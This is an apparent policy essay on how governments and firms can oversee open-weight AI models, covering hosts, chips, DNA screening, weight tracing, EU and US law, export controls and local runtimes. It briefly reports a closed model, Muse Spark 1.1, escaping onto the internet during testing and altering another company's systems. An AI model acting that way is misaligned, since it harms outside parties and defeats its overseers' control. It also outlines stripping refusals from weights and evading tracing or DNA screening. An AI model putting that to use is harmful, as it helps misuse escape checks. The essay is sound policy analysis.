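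Companies that run open models for customers have more control, because they can filter requests and close accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should abandon export controls and focus on the firms that provide access to models. But a customer who loses an account with one host can try another. Muse Spark Open had at least seven hosts on its first day.

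Lawfare mentions liability for companies that host Chinese models as part of the US debate. The threat of lawsuits would give hosts a reason to monitor their customers more closely. It could also make them refuse harmless security work, and a customer frustrated by refusals can download the same weights and run them without a host monitoring their use.

### Cloud providers and chips

Cloud companies know who rents their machines, can cut off a customer's access, and can watch for unusually large orders. These checks suit large jobs, such as training a new model or running hundreds of attacking agents at once.

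They would probably miss the work on open weights that worries people most. Anthropic needed about 2,200 processor hours to strip the refusals from GLM-5.3, which one rented eight-processor server could do in under 12 days. An order of that size wouldn't stand out. MacCarthy also concedes that US law can't easily reach foreign data centres, and he wants the United States to seek China's cooperation, as it already has against online scam centres.

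Governments can also act earlier in the supply chain by limiting sales of advanced chips, which can make it harder for a rival to train strong models or serve them to millions of people. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns against treating chips as a permanent chokepoint, because developers adapt their methods, enforcement has gaps and the grey market is growing faster than the agencies that police it. It recommends several layers of control, including limits on the computing power available for training and on access to models where they run.

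Neither layer helps much with small models. Someone with a gaming card already has the chip needed to run one, and no government could restrict sales of gaming cards without affecting millions of people who want them for games. Some researchers propose processors that can prove to an outsider what software they are running. These might one day let inspectors check a data centre without reading its customers' text, but they would not change the computers people already own.

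### Employers, banks and DNA suppliers

An organisation that uses an open model keeps full control over its copy, even offline. It can decide which models staff may install, limit what an agent can access and replace a faulty version. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered all federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their IT systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

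Orders like this can prevent accidents and sabotage inside an organisation, but they don't touch criminals, who write their own rules.

The last chance to stop misuse is when someone tries to use a model's output to cause harm. A bank can hold a suspicious payment, a software company can patch the flaw an attacker wants to use, and a social media company can remove a network of fake accounts. None of them needs to know which model the offender used or where it ran, so these defences work just as well when the model is used offline.

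DNA suppliers are the main example in biology of oversight that remains after a model is released. Laboratories order synthetic DNA from specialised firms, many of which compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. A person can design a sequence on an offline computer, but normally still has to buy the DNA.

Many countries don't require DNA suppliers to screen orders, and an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't. Some laboratories can also make short stretches of DNA on their own benchtop machines, without placing an order. In 2025, Microsoft researchers showed that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The software's makers then issued a fix that caught most. Universal screening would still be one of the better investments against misuse of local models, because it doesn't require monitoring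 private computers.

### How to trace an altered copy

Someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, rename it and pass it on as their own. Investigators can trace the origin of such a model mainly by comparing its weights with those of known models, or by looking for a mark that the original developer hid in the weights.

Family resemblance works because fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly. An investigator can treat the weights of each model as one long list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If fine-tuning adds a change in a direction unrelated to the original weights, the result is

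similarity = 1 ÷ √(1 + r²)

where r is the size of the change relative to the size of the original weights. A change a tenth as large as the weights leaves a similarity of 0.995, and even a change half as large leaves 0.89. Two models that started from different random numbers would typically score within about 0.001 of zero on a list of a million weights. With the files in hand, an investigator can recognise an ordinary fine-tuned copy with near certainty, and quantisation shouldn't hide it either.

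A careful thief can defeat the simple version of this test by swapping the positions of units in the neural network and rearranging the next layer to match. The model then works exactly as before, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. Investigators can try to match the units up again, though this takes more work.

Distillation is harder to trace because a distilled model has its own weights from the start, which won't resemble the original's. Investigators have to rely on similar mistakes or phrasing instead, and two models may share those just because they learned from the same websites.

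The other method is to watermark the weights. A developer can train a model to give particular odd answers to secret questions, or hide a pattern in the numbers themselves. Suppose there are five secret questions, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving each odd answer. It would give all five by luck once in ten billion times (0.01⁵), so a full match is very strong evidence. A failed match means little, because further training may have erased the mark. Secret questions have the advantage that an investigator can put them to a model that is available only through an app or API.

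Tracing sometimes needs no special method. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which draws on the House report discussed below.

Casper and colleagues still count tracing among the unsolved technical problems of open models. They add that it is hard to decide who is accountable for a fault when developers in several countries have altered a model in turn. Tracing is most reliable when users haven't tried to hide anything. Even then, it can identify the model a copy came from but not the person who ran it, and nobody can test a copy on an offline machine without getting hold of the machine.

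### The law in Europe and California

The legal duties fall mostly on developers and mostly before release. The table lists the three sets of rules that matter most for the companies in this debate.

| Rules | Which models they cover | How they treat open release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Exempt from some paperwork, but not from the extra duties |
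| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No exemption |
| White House framework | Closed US models with leading hacking ability | Exempt, according to press reports |

Under the EU Act, a developer of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with details of the model's design and use. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. To qualify for the exemption, the licence must let people use, change and share the model freely. Muse Glimmer's permissive licence would probably qualify, but Muse Spark Open's probably would not, because it limits commercial use.

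The exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that limit. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not it publishes the weights.

Small early versions will often fall under the limit. At about six operations per weight for each token, training a model with 30 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens, an invented but plausible figure, takes

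6 × 30 billion × 20 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a third of the European limit and less than a twenty-fifth of California's. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion weights at a time, so it would cross the European limit only after training on about 42 trillion tokens. The computing power used in training, like training cost, is a poor guide to how capable models are when they get much of their skill from distillation or better post-training.

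The Act gives regulators little control over a model after its release. The Commission can demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model, but no developer can recall downloaded weights. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals, which costs a few thousand dollars, uses far less. The Act's duties for users also exclude purely personal use, so someone running a model at home has almost no obligations under it, although criminal law still applies.

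California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, counts publishing a model for others to copy and modify as deploying it. Developers above the law's limit must publish a report on each new model, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. All of these developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million.

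The Californian law has no shutdown requirement. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, did have one, but it covered only copies under the developer's control. Incident reporting in both Europe and California has the same weakness, because developers can report only what they learn about, and they learn very little about copies on other people's machines. These gaps support the 2025 claim by Özcan and colleagues that existing rules were not equipped for the risks of open weights.

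### Does the White House framework reach open models?

The executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) describes the terms. Developers would give the government and selected partners up to 30 days' access before release. Classified tests of skill at attacking and defending computers would determine which models qualify. The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

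Officials went through the finished framework with AI companies on 4 August. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that only makers of closed American models with leading hacking abilities would be asked to submit them, and that American open models were exempt. Gao cites two people familiar with the meeting who said Trump's advisers told the companies that the government would not test open models under the framework for now. Chinese open models seem to fall outside it too, since it applies only to closed American ones. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that an exempt model might face review later if its abilities improved sharply.

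Outsiders can't check any of this against the framework's text. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question not yet publicly settled. The framework almost certainly doesn't cover open models at present, but the evidence is consistent press reports about a secret document.

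MacCarthy thinks the exemption is a mistake and cites Meta as an example. While an outside firm was testing the hacking skills of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, a configuration error let the model onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy says it makes no sense to excuse that version from the same rigorous testing just because people will be able to download it.

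Opponents reply that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can remove its safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can sometimes remove the safeguards from closed models too. A better answer is to test the model with its refusals already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Governments can arrange tests before release without the framework, even when they don't regulate the developer, as the American and British AI institutes did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. But these tests depend on the developer's goodwill, so they don't give anyone the power to stop a release.

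### Export controls before and after publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published its weights, but only at the right chokepoints. These are mainly the points where there is someone the government can give orders to.

Before publication, one company holds a model's weights. This allowed the Commerce Department to cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 by requiring a licence before any foreign person used them. In principle, a government could use the same kind of power to stop a developer from posting a dangerous model online.

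US government restrictions on publishing model weights would face legal trouble because publishing weights may count as speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from most government restrictions. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks that question is still unclear and that any licensing system should include protections for free speech either way. Just Security objects on practical grounds that export controls would require a developer to check the identity of everyone who wanted its model, which would end open access as people now understand it and do little about misuse inside the United States.

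Once a model's weights are published, there is no exporter left to license. US export rules have long exempted most published software and technology. A January 2025 rule controlled the weights of the largest models but exempted open ones, and the Trump administration later dropped it. The government can still control related trade, such as chip sales and dealings with named companies.

Export restrictions do little about a model that is already out. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List under its older name, Zhipu, so firms need a licence to sell it American technology. The listing may make its next model slower or more expensive to train, but it didn't stop Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, and it doesn't stop Americans from downloading it.

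Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on the list for distilling American models. He describes a mix of technical defences, limits on government purchases and support for American open models.

### What the House chairmen propose

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese open models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare these models with the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it and build it into a product without saying where it came from.

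Bot Mutiny's summary says that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in a support assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash had approved 25 families of Chinese models and put them to real use. It told investigators that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost at once.

The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

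- start a national programme to build American open models;
- set a standard for recording where a model comes from;
- create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components inside a product;
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure;
- test Chinese models systematically.

The bar would also cover federal systems and allow a narrow waiver, according to Bot Mutiny.

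A list of components would be useful whatever country a model comes from. If somebody found a backdoor or a dangerous fault in a popular open model, a hospital could check whether any of its software contains that model. Buyers can't easily find this out today, as the case of Composer 2 shows. But the list would depend on suppliers telling the truth, and the tracing methods described above could only sometimes verify their claims.

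Barring models by nationality is a blunter measure. It addresses the chairmen's main concerns, sabotage and dependence on Beijing, but does almost nothing to stop a criminal with a private copy of GLM-5.3, because that person isn't seeking federal contracts. An American model of equal ability would be just as useful to the criminal, and the chairmen also want more such models.

The report cites public accounts of break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek also sells hosted access, so we can't tell from the model's name whether it ran on the attacker's own machine.

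### Governing use on private machines

Sokhansanj thinks rules written for companies largely fail when people run models locally. As a starting point for discussion, he proposes safe runtime environments, monitoring spread among many open-source projects, a role for communities in setting rules, and legal protection for people who act responsibly. These proposals differ a great deal in how much they would reduce privacy.

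A runtime is the program that loads a model's weights and produces its answers. A safe runtime could block certain requests, stop an agent from reaching files it doesn't need, or warn the owner that someone has altered the model. Sokhansanj wants it to be configurable, so a school might choose strict settings and a security company loose ones. All the checking could happen on the user's machine, without sending data to anyone.

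An optional safe runtime would help people who want protection from a faulty or sabotaged model. It would not restrain anyone who wants to do harm, because they could run the weights in another program. A government could only address this by making the safe runtime compulsory and checking that people used it. Computers would then have to refuse unapproved software or report on their owners, and lawyers with confidential files and activists under hostile governments would lose the privacy that made them choose a local model. A determined criminal might still use an old computer without the checks.

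Community oversight intrudes much less on privacy as long as it stays in public places. Volunteers and researchers could examine models on download sites, report ones that hide a backdoor and agree on warnings for altered versions. Open-source software already depends on this kind of work. But some communities exist to share models that don't refuse requests, and their members won't report each other. Volunteers also can't see what someone does with a model after downloading it. If they tried to find out, they would be spying on neighbours and colleagues in a way we would object to if a government did it.

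A liability safe harbour would protect a developer or user from some lawsuits if they had followed agreed precautions. For an early version, these could include testing the model with its refusals removed, publishing the results and warning known users about faults. The evidence would come from the developer's own records, so nobody would have to inspect a private computer. But if the precautions were too weak, developers could follow them and leave victims with nobody to sue. The protection should therefore lapse if a developer hides a known danger, and the precautions would need revising as attacks improve.

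Safe harbours and voluntary runtimes are worth trying because they put little burden on people who have done nothing wrong, but neither would stop a competent attacker working offline. Against such an attacker, DNA screening, faster patching and ordinary police work would help governments more than any scheme to monitor what people run at home.
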